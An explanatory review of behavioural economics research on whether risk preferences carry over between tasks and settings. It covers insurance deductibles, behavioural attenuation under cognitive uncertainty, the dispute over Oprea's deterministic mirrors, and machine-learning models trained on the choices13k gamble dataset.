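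These clusters reflect how people rank relative to one another. Even if everyone with a high λ also shows a strong endowment effect, the λ that fits their choices about gambles may predict the wrong price for the mug.

### Insurance and pension choices

Laboratory stakes are small. In the balloon task, a participant who stopped at 32 pumps instead of 64 would have given up only about €1 over all 30 balloons, and only if the researchers picked that task for payment. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that such payments may be too small to reveal people's real preferences. Insurance choices involve larger sums, and people make them for their own reasons.

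*Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) studied the deductibles households chose for car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim the household pays itself. Suppose cutting it from $500 to $250 costs an extra $20 a year. The lower deductible saves $250 when there is a claim, so it breaks even on average if the household has an 8% chance of claiming that year. A household with a 4% chance that buys it is paying $20 for cover worth $10 on average, and an economist can work out how risk-averse the household must be to accept that price.

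If risk aversion is a fixed property of a household, the household should show the same risk aversion when insuring its car and its home. Barseghyan and colleagues rejected this hypothesis, and their analysis suggested that many households were more risk-averse about their homes. But the test assumes that households know their chances of claiming and maximise expected utility. A family that overestimates the risk of a burglary but not of a car crash would look more risk-averse about its home even if its attitude to risk were the same for both.

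Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, asked the less demanding question of whether people who take more risk than their peers in one choice also do so in others. They studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa who had to choose from new sets of benefits in 2004. The employees chose levels of health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how much of their contributions to a 401(k), an American workplace pension account, to put in low-risk funds.

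The ranking was most consistent between similar choices. The rank correlation was 0.59 between the two kinds of disability insurance and 0.40 between health and drug insurance. For other pairs of insurance choices it was between 0.17 and 0.28. Pension choices were almost unrelated to any of the insurance choices, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.06.

Although the correlations were only 0.2, Einav and colleagues found that a person's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as the detailed demographic information an insurer could otherwise use. The correlations hardly changed when the researchers controlled for predicted and actual claims, so they don't seem to come mainly from sickly people buying more of every kind of insurance.

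Some of the agreement may arise because the employees chose all five kinds of insurance on the same worksheet. Someone who habitually picks the most generous option in each row would look consistently cautious. Dropping the employees whose choices all matched the defaults did not weaken the correlations, which makes inattention a less likely explanation.

Einav and colleagues also estimated that a single level of risk aversion could explain the choices in all six domains for only about 30% of employees. The estimate already allows for differences between domains that are the same for every employee, such as the whole workforce being more cautious about dental insurance than about pensions.

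The two studies are compatible, because people's levels of risk aversion can change from one setting to another while their ranking stays the same. An insurer may be able to tell from car policies which customers are relatively cautious, but it can't use the same risk-aversion figure to predict which home deductible they will choose.

The size of the stakes also affects whether attitudes to risk carry over from one choice to another. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles in three kinds of property insurance with their limits in two kinds of liability insurance. The ranking of households was stable across choices with stakes of the same magnitude but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

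Some later work assumes that risk preferences are stable. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) assume that a household has the same preferences across three lines of insurance. They use this assumption to narrow down the household's preference parameters in a model that allows for several alternatives to expected utility theory. This can make estimates more precise, but only if the assumption is right.

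### Noisy measures or preferences made on the spot

The disagreement between tasks has two main explanations. One is that people have a stable attitude to risk and the tasks measure it badly. The other is that people construct a preference when they are given a task, using whatever its layout and wording bring to mind, so a different task leads to a different preference.

Differences in average risk-taking between tasks can't establish whether attitudes to risk carry over, because noise can produce them. Suppose people choose between two gambles in each of ten rows, and someone who cares only about average winnings would take the riskier one in two rows. A person who clicks at random would take it in about five and look risk-seeking. If the riskier gamble had the higher average in eight rows, the same random clicking would look like caution. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The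 link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that cognitive ability had no correlation with risk-taking on average across behavioural tasks, but that the relationship varied widely between tasks, in ways that the design of the choices could explain. Errors that push scores up in one task and down in another would produce this pattern.

Correlations are more informative. If every task measured the same stable trait plus random error, two tasks should correlate about as well with each other as each does with itself on another day. In the Basel–Berlin study, behavioural measures correlated at 0.46 with themselves six months later but at only 0.08 with one another. Random error alone can't explain that gap, so people seem to respond to each task in a lasting way that is specific to that task. This fits the idea of constructed preferences, since a person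 may construct the same answer each time they do the same task.

A much larger analysis is less conclusive. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures from 579,114 respondents in long-running surveys. They estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for questionnaires about attitudes, 0.60 for reported activities and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. The average correlation between behavioural tasks was 0.20.

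With reliabilities of 0.25, noise would limit the correlation between two measures of the same trait to 0.25. The observed correlation of 0.20 is close to that maximum, so these tasks may have much more in common than it suggests. The calculation is rough, because the two averages don't come from exactly the same sets of measures. The tasks were also more alike than those in Basel and Berlin. They all concerned financial matters such as investments, gambling and insurance, while the Basel–Berlin battery included balloons, cards and a traffic test.

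Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that unreliability is the main problem, because it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in correlations between pairs of measures. But that figure only measures how much reliability explains the differences between pairs. If every task had a reliability of 0.25, reliability would explain none of those differences, even though it would weaken every correlation.

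Noise is a poorer explanation for the gap between tasks and questionnaires. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 or less between different types of measure. Correcting a correlation of 0.1 for reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.61 raises it to only about 0.26, so even error-free tasks and questionnaires would mostly measure different things.

The two explanations also imply different results when researchers combine several tasks. If the tasks share a stable trait, averaging them should cancel some of the noise and give a score that is more stable over time. This happened with R, which drew mainly on questionnaires and reported activities. But the factor that Frey and colleagues extracted from the lottery tasks was not substantially more stable than the individual tasks. They suggest that it may capture a passing state rather than a lasting trait. This conclusion is tentative because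 only 109 people took the retest, but it is a reason not to assume that a longer battery of gambles would reveal how Ana feels about risk in general.

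## Weak responses to changing facts, tested across many kinds of decision

Even if people construct their preferences on the spot, they may do so in a similar way each time. Some economists think this could explain many separately named biases. They propose that people who are unsure how to work out the best answer stay near a default, so their answers change too little when the facts change. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) call this weak response behavioral attenuation and the doubt behind it cognitive uncertainty. Cognitive uncertainty is doubt about one's own decision. For example, Ana may know that a lottery ticket has exactly a 10% chance of winning and still be unsure what she would pay for it.

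### One formula for several biases

In the model, a person's average answer is

$$\text{answer} = \lambda \times \text{best answer} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{default}$$

The default is the answer the person would give without thinking about the details. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the λ for loss aversion in prospect theory. With λ = 0.6 and a default of 50, the person answers 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 when the best answer is 90, and 26 when it is 10. The person's answer therefore changes by 48 points when the best answer changes by 80.

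This compression looks like a different bias in each task. Suppose Ana cares only about average winnings and puts a dollar value on gambles that pay $100 or nothing. She values a 10% chance at $26, though its average winnings are $10, and a 90% chance at $74 instead of $90. A researcher who fitted prospect theory to these answers would conclude that she overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

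Suppose a coin toss selects one of two bags. Bag A has 90 red balls out of 100, and bag B has 10. Ana sees a red ball drawn from the selected bag. The chance that the bag is A is now 90%, but she says 74%. Psychologists call this tendency to update too little "conservatism". If bag A had only a 1% chance of being selected, the correct answer after a red ball would be about 8%. Ana would say 25%, and a psychologist might call this base-rate neglect.

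Enke and colleagues derive λ by assuming that people combine two sources of information. Thinking about the problem gives them a noisy estimate of the best answer, and they also have a prior expectation centred on the default. If the noise has variance σₐ² and the prior expectation has variance σ₀², then

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

Variances of 900 for the expectation and 600 for the noise give λ = 0.6. Doubling the noise variance lowers λ to 0.43. Halving the variance of the expectation has the same effect, because a person with a firmer expectation adjusts it less when they think about the details.

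Other processes can produce the same average. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, note that people might work out the answer with probability λ and otherwise choose at random around the default. Suppose the best answer is 90, the default is 50 and λ is 0.6. Under the first process, people answer around 74, while under the second, 60% answer around 90 and the rest are scattered around 50. The average is 74 in both cases, but if the second process is right, a model that expects most people to answer 74 would predict individual answers badly.

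Enke and Graeber tested the idea on gambles, belief updating and stock market forecasts. After participants valued a gamble, they said how certain they were that its true value to them lay within 50 cents of their answer. When they reported no uncertainty, their valuation rose by about 0.73% of the prize for each percentage point added to the chance of winning. At 50% uncertainty, it rose by only about 0.40%. In the belief task, participants' estimates rose by 0.71 percentage points for each point added to the correct probability when they reported no uncertainty, and by about 0.50 points at 50% uncertainty.

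These are correlations, so Enke and Graeber also made some problems harder without changing the correct answers, for instance by writing a 10% chance of winning as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. This raised reported uncertainty by 45% in gambles and 48% in belief tasks, and answers moved closer to the middle. If prospect theory's γ were a fixed property of a person, rewriting a probability as an arithmetic problem would not change how much weight they gave it.

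### Thirty tasks, each with one changing number

Enke and colleagues then ran 31 online experiments with about 8,200 participants and 89,000 decisions. Outside experts proposed ten of the tasks, which makes it less likely that the researchers simply chose tasks that suited their theory. In each experiment, participants usually made 11 decisions while one relevant number changed. Six of the tasks were:

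| Task | Decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort supply | How many counting exercises to do | Pay per exercise |
| Savings | How much of $10 to save for six months | Interest rate |
| Fairness | How much of a winner's prize to give to the loser | Chance that the winner won on merit |
| Multitasking | How to divide 135 hours between training two horses | Share of each horse's prize money |
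| Tax estimation | How much tax a household owes | Household income |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate | Payoff if both players cooperate |

After each decision, participants reported how certain they were that they had made their best decision. In the effort task, for example, they estimated the chance that their best choice was within one exercise of the number they had chosen. Comprehension questions checked that they understood the question was about their own decision, not about whether they would receive the money.

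The researchers fitted a line to the decisions in each task. Its slope measured how strongly people responded to the changing number, and they let the slope vary with reported uncertainty. For example, if people with no uncertainty do two more exercises for each extra 10 cents of pay, and people with 50% uncertainty do one more, the second group's response is 50% weaker.

Higher uncertainty went with a weaker response in 28 of the 30 main tasks (93%), and the link was statistically significant at the 5% level in 24. The two exceptions were the prisoner's dilemma and a task about saving water for a possible drought, where the link was close to zero. (In the 31st experiment, the changing number should not affect the decision.) On average, responses were 33% weaker at 50% uncertainty than at zero, and in the effort task they were 87% weaker. The 2026 version of the paper, which Enke lists as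 forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*, gives the same 93% figure.

Eight tasks had an objectively correct answer, so the researchers could compare people's responses with the ideal ones. The average response was too weak in all eight. Preferences can't explain why an estimate of a tax bill responds too weakly to income, whereas someone's savings may respond weakly to interest rates because they want the money now.

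Careless participants could create a false link by reporting uncertainty and making decisions at random. But the results were very similar when the researchers excluded every decision with zero reported uncertainty, and participants also reported less uncertainty on easy problems. Raising incentives tenfold in five tasks made little difference.

In 26 of the 30 tasks, Enke and colleagues found a reversal that compression would produce but caution would not. With a gamble, for example, compression makes uncertain people value it more when the chance of winning is low and less when it is high. Caution would make them value it less at every probability.

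People often respond more strongly near the ends of a scale, which a fixed λ doesn't explain. Going from no chance of winning to a 5% chance, for example, tends to affect them more than going from 40% to 45%. To account for this, the researchers identified points where each problem should become easy, such as a wage of zero, before they collected the data. In most tasks the median uncertainty was zero at these points, and it rose with distance from them. Responses were weaker where average uncertainty was higher, with a correlation of −0.48 across tasks and parameter values. λ can therefore vary within a task, and this variation helps produce the curve that prospect theory attributes to probability weighting.

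### Average people and individual people

Each person took part in only one of these experiments, so the results show that attenuation recurs on average, but can't show whether someone who responds weakly to wages also responds weakly to interest rates.

There is reason to expect individual consistency to be modest. When Enke and colleagues replaced the uncertainty of each decision with each person's average uncertainty, the average reduction in responses fell from 33% to 8.8%. Some of this drop may come from people interpreting the certainty scale differently. But much of the original effect came from the same person being more uncertain about some decisions than others, so knowing that someone is generally unsure is much less useful than knowing which decisions they are unsure about.

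Enke and Graeber had data on the same people in two tasks. When people repeated an identical problem, their reported uncertainty correlated at about 0.7 between attempts. Their uncertainty about a stock market forecast correlated at only 0.19 with their average uncertainty about gambles, and at 0.35 with their average uncertainty in belief updating. The forecast was a single question, so measurement error lowers these last two figures somewhat. They are still higher than most of the correlations between classic biases, but they measure how unsure people feel, not how weakly their decisions respond to changing facts.

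### Prospect theory's patterns without risk

If probability weighting comes from difficulty rather than a feeling about risk, it should also appear in difficult problems that involve no risk. Ryan Oprea, one of the economists behind the attenuation study, tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). He showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money and compared two ways of paying them. In a lottery, participants received the contents of one box opened at random, while in a "deterministic mirror" they received the average amount in all 100 boxes.

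If 90 boxes contain $25 and ten are empty, the lottery gives a 90% chance of $25, while the mirror pays $22.50 for certain. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is therefore a mistake, regardless of a person's attitude to risk.

Oprea had the same people value both kinds of payment and found similar errors in both. They overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, as though they were weighting probabilities. The pattern reversed for losses, as it does in gambles.

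They also appeared loss averse when they had nothing to lose. Suppose half the boxes contain $20 and half contain a loss of $10. The lottery might cost a participant $10, but the mirror pays $5 for certain, so anyone who prefers $0 to the mirror gives up $5. Yet participants gave losses extra weight in mirrors as well as in lotteries. People who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what economists interpret as risk preference is a response to complexity.

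The correlation between lotteries and mirrors is an example of individual consistency, but the two tasks looked almost identical and people did them in the same session. The correlation doesn't suggest that someone's errors with boxes would predict their choice of insurance.

Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and attributed the similarity to a confusing design. They point out that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants also violated dominance 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Valuing ten full boxes more highly than 25 would be a violation.

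Noise of this kind can produce the pattern that prospect theory describes. Suppose half the participants value each mirror correctly and the other half pick an amount at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's average value is $7.50 for a $2.50 mirror and $17.50 for a $22.50 mirror. The group seems to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, although nobody does. If the same people also answer randomly in the lotteries, the noise will make errors in the two tasks correlate.

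In a revised version of the comment, Banki and colleagues report that participants who probably understood the task valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. This is evidence that risk itself matters, but it isn't decisive, because people who answer every comprehension question correctly may also be better at arithmetic. They could find the mirrors easy to value and still be unsure what a lottery is worth to them, since calculating its average payout isn't enough to decide that.

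In an initial response to a draft of the comment, Oprea objects that some of its criticisms refute claims he never made and doesn't need for his argument that complexity influences lottery valuations. The blog Data Colada also criticized his paper for not explaining how complexity leads to the same predictions as prospect theory. In a short reply to the blog, Oprea denies that he rejected prospect theory. He notes that it has always been a descriptive theory and that researchers have long disagreed about what it describes. On this view, the mirrors raise the question of whether the formula describes people's tastes or their mistakes, but don't refute the formula itself.

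The dispute affects how far one can generalise from the mirrors, but the wider case for attenuation doesn't depend on them. Enke and colleagues excluded people who twice failed their comprehension checks, which was 19% of potential participants. Enke and Graeber also showed that making problems harder can increase apparent probability weighting in ordinary gambles. They found almost no probability weighting in the median decision when people reported no uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with Banki and colleagues' result for people who understood the instructions. But the two groups aren't equivalent, because someone can understand a lottery perfectly and still be unsure what it is worth.

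### Predicting the size of the bias

The attenuation principle predicted the direction of an effect well in many unfamiliar tasks, but predicting its size is harder. At 50% uncertainty, the reduction in people's responses ranged from about zero to 87%, so applying the 33% average to the effort task would have badly underestimated the reduction there. Enke and colleagues fitted a separate line to each task. A test of transfer would instead fit λ and the default on some tasks and use them to predict how strongly people respond in another.

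To do this, one would need to know what fixes λ. The model relates it to mental noise, but nobody can observe that noise directly. Enke and Graeber approximate it from reported uncertainty:

$$\lambda = \max(0,\ 1 - g \times \text{cognitive uncertainty})$$

They estimate the number g, which they write as γ, from the same decisions they are trying to explain. If g is 1, an uncertainty of 40% gives λ = 0.6.

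Reusing g in another task would be risky because reported uncertainty depends on the range the researcher asks about. Suppose Ana answers 60, and her beliefs about her best answer follow a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10. She should report 92% uncertainty if asked whether her best answer is within 1 point of 60, but only 32% if asked whether it is within 10 points. With g = 1, the first report gives λ = 0.08 and the second gives λ = 0.68, although her beliefs are the same. Enke and Graeber warn against comparing uncertainty levels between domains for this reason. A modeller also has to run the new task to obtain these reports, which limits their value for predicting behaviour in advance.

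The default is also hard to predict. Enke and Graeber estimated defaults of about 50% for beliefs and 40% of the prize for gambles, but they have no general theory of where defaults come from. One idea is that people begin by treating all possible outcomes as equally likely, so with ten outcomes the default would be nearer 10%. Enke and Graeber tested this by increasing the number of outcomes from two to ten without changing the relevant facts, and the results were mixed.

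The default determines whether a person's answer is too high or too low. If the best answer is 60 and λ is 0.6, a default of 50 gives an answer of 56, while a default of 70 gives 64. A modeller who doesn't know Ana's default might correctly predict that the time she allows for getting to the airport will respond too weakly to traffic, but can't say whether she will be early or late on a particular day.

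Even the prediction that more noise means weaker responses relies on assumptions about people's prior expectations. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) shows mathematically that the prediction can fail if those expectations are lopsided or not log-concave (log-concavity rules out multiple peaks and very heavy tails). People could easily have lopsided expectations about quantities such as prices, which can't fall below zero but have no fixed upper limit.

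The response can also weaken in one range and strengthen in another. *Huge If True* (2026) examines how investors react when a company's earnings differ from analysts' forecasts. Uncertainty about what earnings mean for a company's value made investors less responsive overall, but more responsive to earnings close to the analysts' consensus. A single λ below 1 would mispredict the reaction to these small surprises.

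Enke and colleagues also note that they studied only decisions where people should respond to one main changing number and were paying attention to it. Their results don't explain framing effects, where people respond too strongly rather than too weakly. Real decisions often involve several changing facts, and someone may overreact to the most noticeable one while neglecting the rest. When the researchers prompted people to compare very small and very large values before deciding, they found mixed evidence that this reduced attenuation.

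## Neural networks trained on 13,000 gambles and tested on other data

Transfer is easier to test within a single task, such as choosing between two gambles. Researchers collect people's choices on many gambles, fit a model to some of the gambles, and check how closely it predicts the share of people who choose each option in the rest. In some tests, the people and the setting also differ from those in the training data.

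### One problem as a participant saw it

The largest collection of this kind is *choices13k*, which Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues introduced in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). It contained 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, made by participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

Each problem offered two gambles. On one example screen, option B paid 1 with probability 0.6, 44 with probability 0.1, 48 with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.2. The participant chose B and won 50, then learned that option A would have paid 16. Each participant faced 20 problems and saw results like these in 16 of them. They earned $0.75 plus 10% of one reward picked at random.

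For each problem, participants chose between the same two gambles five times. The researchers calculated how often each person chose B, then took the mean across everyone who had faced that problem, about 16 people on average. Models trained on this dataset therefore usually predict the share of choices going to B, such as 62%, rather than what a particular person would choose.

Researchers in this field usually score predictions by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares. If a model predicts 70% and the observed share is 60%, the squared gap is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. These numbers are small, so papers often multiply them by 100, and all the errors below are on that scale. An error of 1 means predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points, and an error of 4 means about 20. Even a perfect model would score above zero, because the choices of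 16 people are a noisy estimate of the whole population's choices.

### Teaching a network a theory before showing it people

Before choices13k, the best data came from choice prediction competitions, in which teams predict people's choices in problems whose results the organisers withhold. The 2015 competition had 150 problems. A standard neural network given only the payoffs, probabilities and other displayed details of each problem had an error of 7.39 on the held-out problems, which means its predictions were typically off by 27 points. The competition's baseline, a psychological model called BEAST, had an error of 0.99.

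BEAST stands for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. It assumes that people compare the average payoffs of the two gambles and then adjust the comparison by imagining some outcomes. A person chooses A if

$$[\text{BEV}_A - \text{BEV}_B] + [\text{ST}_A - \text{ST}_B] + e > 0$$

BEV is the best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, ST is the average of the outcomes the person imagines, and e is random noise. The imagined outcomes needn't follow the real odds. People may treat all outcomes as equally likely, assume the worst, care only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, or try to avoid the option they are more likely to regret.

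Suppose option A on the example screen is a sure 16. Option B pays 19.8 on average, so the best estimates favour B by 3.8. Someone who treats B's four outcomes as equally likely imagines an average of 35.75 and likes B even more. Someone who assumes the worst compares 1 with 16. This difference of 15 is larger than 3.8, so they choose A unless noise changes their choice. A also beats B 60% of the time, so it is less likely to cause regret. Someone who considers only whether they gain or lose sees no difference, since both gambles always pay something. BEAST simulates many people who differ in these tendencies and in how noisy they are, and predicts the share who choose each option.

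BEAST has no probability weighting curve and no loss-aversion parameter λ, so its structure differs from that of prospect theory. It can still produce many of the same biases. For example, if people sometimes treat all outcomes as equally likely, they will appear to overweight small probabilities.

Bourgin and colleagues first trained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's answers to about 100,000 new problems they had generated. They then continued training on the small set of human choices, changing the network very gradually so that it kept what it had learned from BEAST and corrected the details. They call the result a cognitive model prior. On the held-out problems from 2015, the network's error was 0.53, compared with 0.70 for the best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning.

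Pretraining helps much less when human data are plentiful. With 1% of the choices13k training data, or about 100 problems, the pretrained network had an error of 1.6, compared with 3.9 for an otherwise identical network without pretraining. With all of the training data, the errors were 0.945 with pretraining and 0.947 without. With about 10,000 problems, the network no longer needed the theory, at least for new gambles of the same kind and new choices from the same population.

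### Relaxing one assumption at a time

An accurate network doesn't show which of its assumptions about people made it accurate. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) addressed this by building several networks, each with fewer restrictions than the one before. They trained the networks on about 9,000 of 9,831 problems at a time and tested them on the rest.

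They began with expected utility theory and softmax choice and had a network learn how much people value each payoff. This model can learn any smooth curve for the value of money, but it can't distort probabilities.

Adding a learned curve for probabilities turns this into a flexible version of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues then let the network combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, as long as it valued each gamble separately. Finally, they removed that restriction. The resulting context-dependent network takes in both gambles at once and outputs the probability of choosing A, so the value of one gamble can depend on the other. The table gives the share of problems in which each model correctly predicted the option most people chose.

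| Model | What it learns from the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A value for each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | A value for each payoff and a weight for each probability | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent network | Any relationship between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two value curves, two weighting curves and when to use each | 84.15% |

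Peterson and colleagues report the improvement in squared error, rather than accuracy, for the network that valued each gamble separately. It was larger than the improvement from expected utility to prospect theory, and letting the two gambles interact produced an even larger one. The differences in accuracy look small partly because accuracy measures only whether a model predicts the more popular option. If 90% of people choose an option, models that predict 55% and 90% both count as correct.

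The learned curves resemble the usual ones in prospect theory, but people overweight fairly small probabilities much less than in typical applications of the theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to using a wider range of problems than the classic studies did. A value of γ estimated from a few dozen carefully chosen gambles would therefore exaggerate the bias in a broader sample, even though the task is the same.

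Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory, did better than the simpler version when the networks had about as much data as earlier studies, but slightly worse when they had more. It can't predict that people will choose a gamble that is worse in every respect, as some participants did. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 other published theories, and none beat prospect theory.

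They then tested which kind of context mattered. Predictions improved only a little when the value of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but a lot when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles. Adding the probabilities brought little further improvement. A commentary, *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021), takes this as evidence that the main fault of popular theories is the assumption that people evaluate each option in isolation.

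The mixture of theories is a simpler model built on this finding. It has two value curves, one that shows loss aversion and one that treats gains and losses alike, and two weighting curves, one that overweights small probabilities and one that is a straight line. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much each curve contributes. When one gamble is plainly worse than the other, the model instead predicts that the same fixed share of people will choose the worse one.

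The mixture was almost as accurate as the unrestricted network and needed less data. The size of the largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs varied best predicted which value curve it used. So a single coefficient for loss aversion doesn't describe even the average participant across all the items in this one task. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths argue in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that a theory whose assumptions match what an unrestricted network has found should need less data to perform about as well as the network. The mixture passes this test, though two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

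Most of these results concern averages, but Peterson and colleagues also fitted the mixture to individual participants and used it to predict decisions left out of the fitting. The average error was 5.8, compared with 6.3 for the best conventional prospect theory formula, fitted the same way. *To each their own theory* (2023) compared theories person by person and found that almost every theory was the best fit for some group of people, though the mixture explained the most overall. Predicting one person's next gamble may therefore require choosing a theory for that person as well as parameters.

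### From online workers to students in a laboratory

Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with 1,000 problems and a new group of participants, but this group was also online. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the models also work for the laboratory data from the competitions.

The task was nearly identical, but much else differed. The laboratory participants were students at two Israeli universities, who made 750 decisions each and earned about 45 shekels on average, including a fee for showing up. The participants in choices13k were American online workers with smaller payments. The two datasets also shared few problems. Thomas and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on both:

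| Training data | Model | Error on laboratory problems | Error on online problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Laboratory | Network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Online | Network without pretraining | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Online | Network pretrained on BEAST | 1.38 | 1.00 |

All of these errors are for held-out problems, and the laboratory column uses the 2015 competition. Comparing numbers within a column is safer than comparing across a row, because the online shares come from fewer people and contain more chance variation. On online problems, the laboratory-trained network had more than twice the error of either network trained online. On laboratory problems, the network trained only on the online choices13k data had almost twice the error of BEAST, even though BEAST's designers had fitted it to fewer than 150 problems.

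Pretraining on BEAST's predictions made the online network better at predicting the students' choices. But BEAST had been fitted to laboratory choices, so the pretrained network had already learned something about students indirectly.

Too few gambles appeared in both datasets to compare the two groups' answers directly, so Thomas and colleagues compared the predictions of a laboratory-trained network and an online-trained network on the same gambles. The two networks' predictions differed most when one option was clearly better, for example because its average payoff was much higher. In those cases, the online-trained network predicted that choices would be split closer to 50/50.

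The clearest cases are dominated gambles. Suppose option A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and option B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A gives at least as good a chance as B of paying any given amount or more. For instance, A has a 95% chance of paying at least $14, compared with 90% for B. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A.

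About 16% of the problems in choices13k have a dominated option. In the laboratory data, people chose the better option between 84% and 100% of the time in 95% of such problems. In the online data, the range was 62% to 97%.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants had similar preferences but followed them less closely. To test this, they took the laboratory-trained network and added two kinds of noise to its predictions. Some participants guess at random, and the rest respond less strongly to whatever makes one option better. If the network predicts that a share p of students will choose an option, the predicted share online is approximately

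$$0.72 \times \frac{p^{0.62}}{p^{0.62} + (1-p)^{0.62}} + 0.28 \times 0.5$$

The guessers make up 28% of participants and choose each option half the time. The exponent of 0.62 moves the predictions for the other participants towards 50%. Together, these adjustments change a prediction of 95% for students to 76% for online participants, and a prediction of 60% to 55%.

For someone who follows the softmax rule, the formula's exponent has the same effect as lowering β by 38% while leaving the values of the gambles unchanged. The guessers add compression towards a default of 50%, as in the attenuation formula.

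Adding the noise reduced the network's error on held-out online problems from 2.77 to 1.53. This closed 84% of the gap with the network trained on online data without pretraining, and 70% of the gap with the pretrained one. Most of the failure to transfer therefore seems to come from differences in how consistently people choose rather than in what they prefer.

Thomas and colleagues estimated the two noise parameters from choices13k, so the prediction did use some online data. The model could still have fit well for the wrong reason, but two parameters leave little room to adapt to individual gambles. Applying a model to a new population may require only enough data to estimate how noisy that population's choices are. But the correction has to change with the population. When Thomas and colleagues left the noise in and tested the network on laboratory problems, its error rose from 0.53 to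 1.43.

The noise formula is also too simple. It assumes that 28% of participants always guess, so it can't predict a share above 86%, yet some observed online shares were much higher. About 16 people answered each problem, so chance could explain part of this. The number of guessers might also vary between problems, because people may have less reason to guess on easy ones.

Lower pay, less practice or a different population could also make online workers' choices less consistent, so the results don't show that these workers are careless. Thomas and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on the quality of data from Mechanical Turk, including a study in which its workers passed an attention check more often than laboratory participants. But a model that has to work in both settings can't represent the online noise as part of human preferences. The mixture of theories comes close to doing so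 for dominated gambles, because the fixed share it uses for them comes from online data.

### Using a theory's predictions as inputs

Pretraining builds a theory into a network's initial weights. BEAST-GB instead keeps the theory intact and gives its predictions to a machine-learning method as extra inputs. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version, with which Bourgin and his co-authors won the 2018 Choice Prediction Competition.

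GB stands for gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the ones before it. For example, one tree might lower the predicted share for B whenever B's worst payoff is a large loss.

The trees in the winning model used 38 features of each problem. Some described the gambles directly, 13 came from breaking BEAST into its psychological mechanisms, and one was BEAST's prediction of the share of people who would choose a gamble. If BEAST predicts 70% for a type of gamble that only 60% of people choose, the trees can learn to correct that prediction while leaving those for other gambles almost unchanged.

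The competition had 210 problems for training and 60 for testing. Plonsky and colleagues score a model's accuracy as the number of people one would have to observe in a new problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7. The runner-up, a purely behavioural model based heavily on BEAST, scored 22.7, and the difference in error between the two was not statistically significant. The only one of the 20 submissions that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with a score of 15.2.

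Machine learning therefore added little to the best behavioural model in this competition. The winner's predictions also correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's. But the model's predictions got worse when Plonsky and colleagues removed either BEAST's prediction or the features based on BEAST's mechanisms.

BEAST also did well in a test that should have favored its rivals. Many of its assumptions concern how people react to feedback, so Plonsky and colleagues tested it on 48 held-out problems where people knew the odds and hadn't yet received any feedback. Its error was 1.00, compared with 1.98 for a version of cumulative prospect theory with random choice. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers fitted BEAST to a larger set of choices that included later trials with feedback.

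The same approach worked on two datasets from games in which players move in turn. For each dataset, Plonsky and colleagues started with an existing theory of play, broke it into features, and gave both the features and the theory's predictions to a machine-learning method. The combination predicted better than the theory alone in both datasets. Only the approach carried over, since BEAST itself is about gambles and the researchers had to fit the new models to data from games.

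*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, covers much more data. In two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. Peterson and colleagues had found that BEAST alone predicted less accurately than their best network once that network had enough data. BEAST is evidently still useful as an input even when it is no longer the best predictor by itself.

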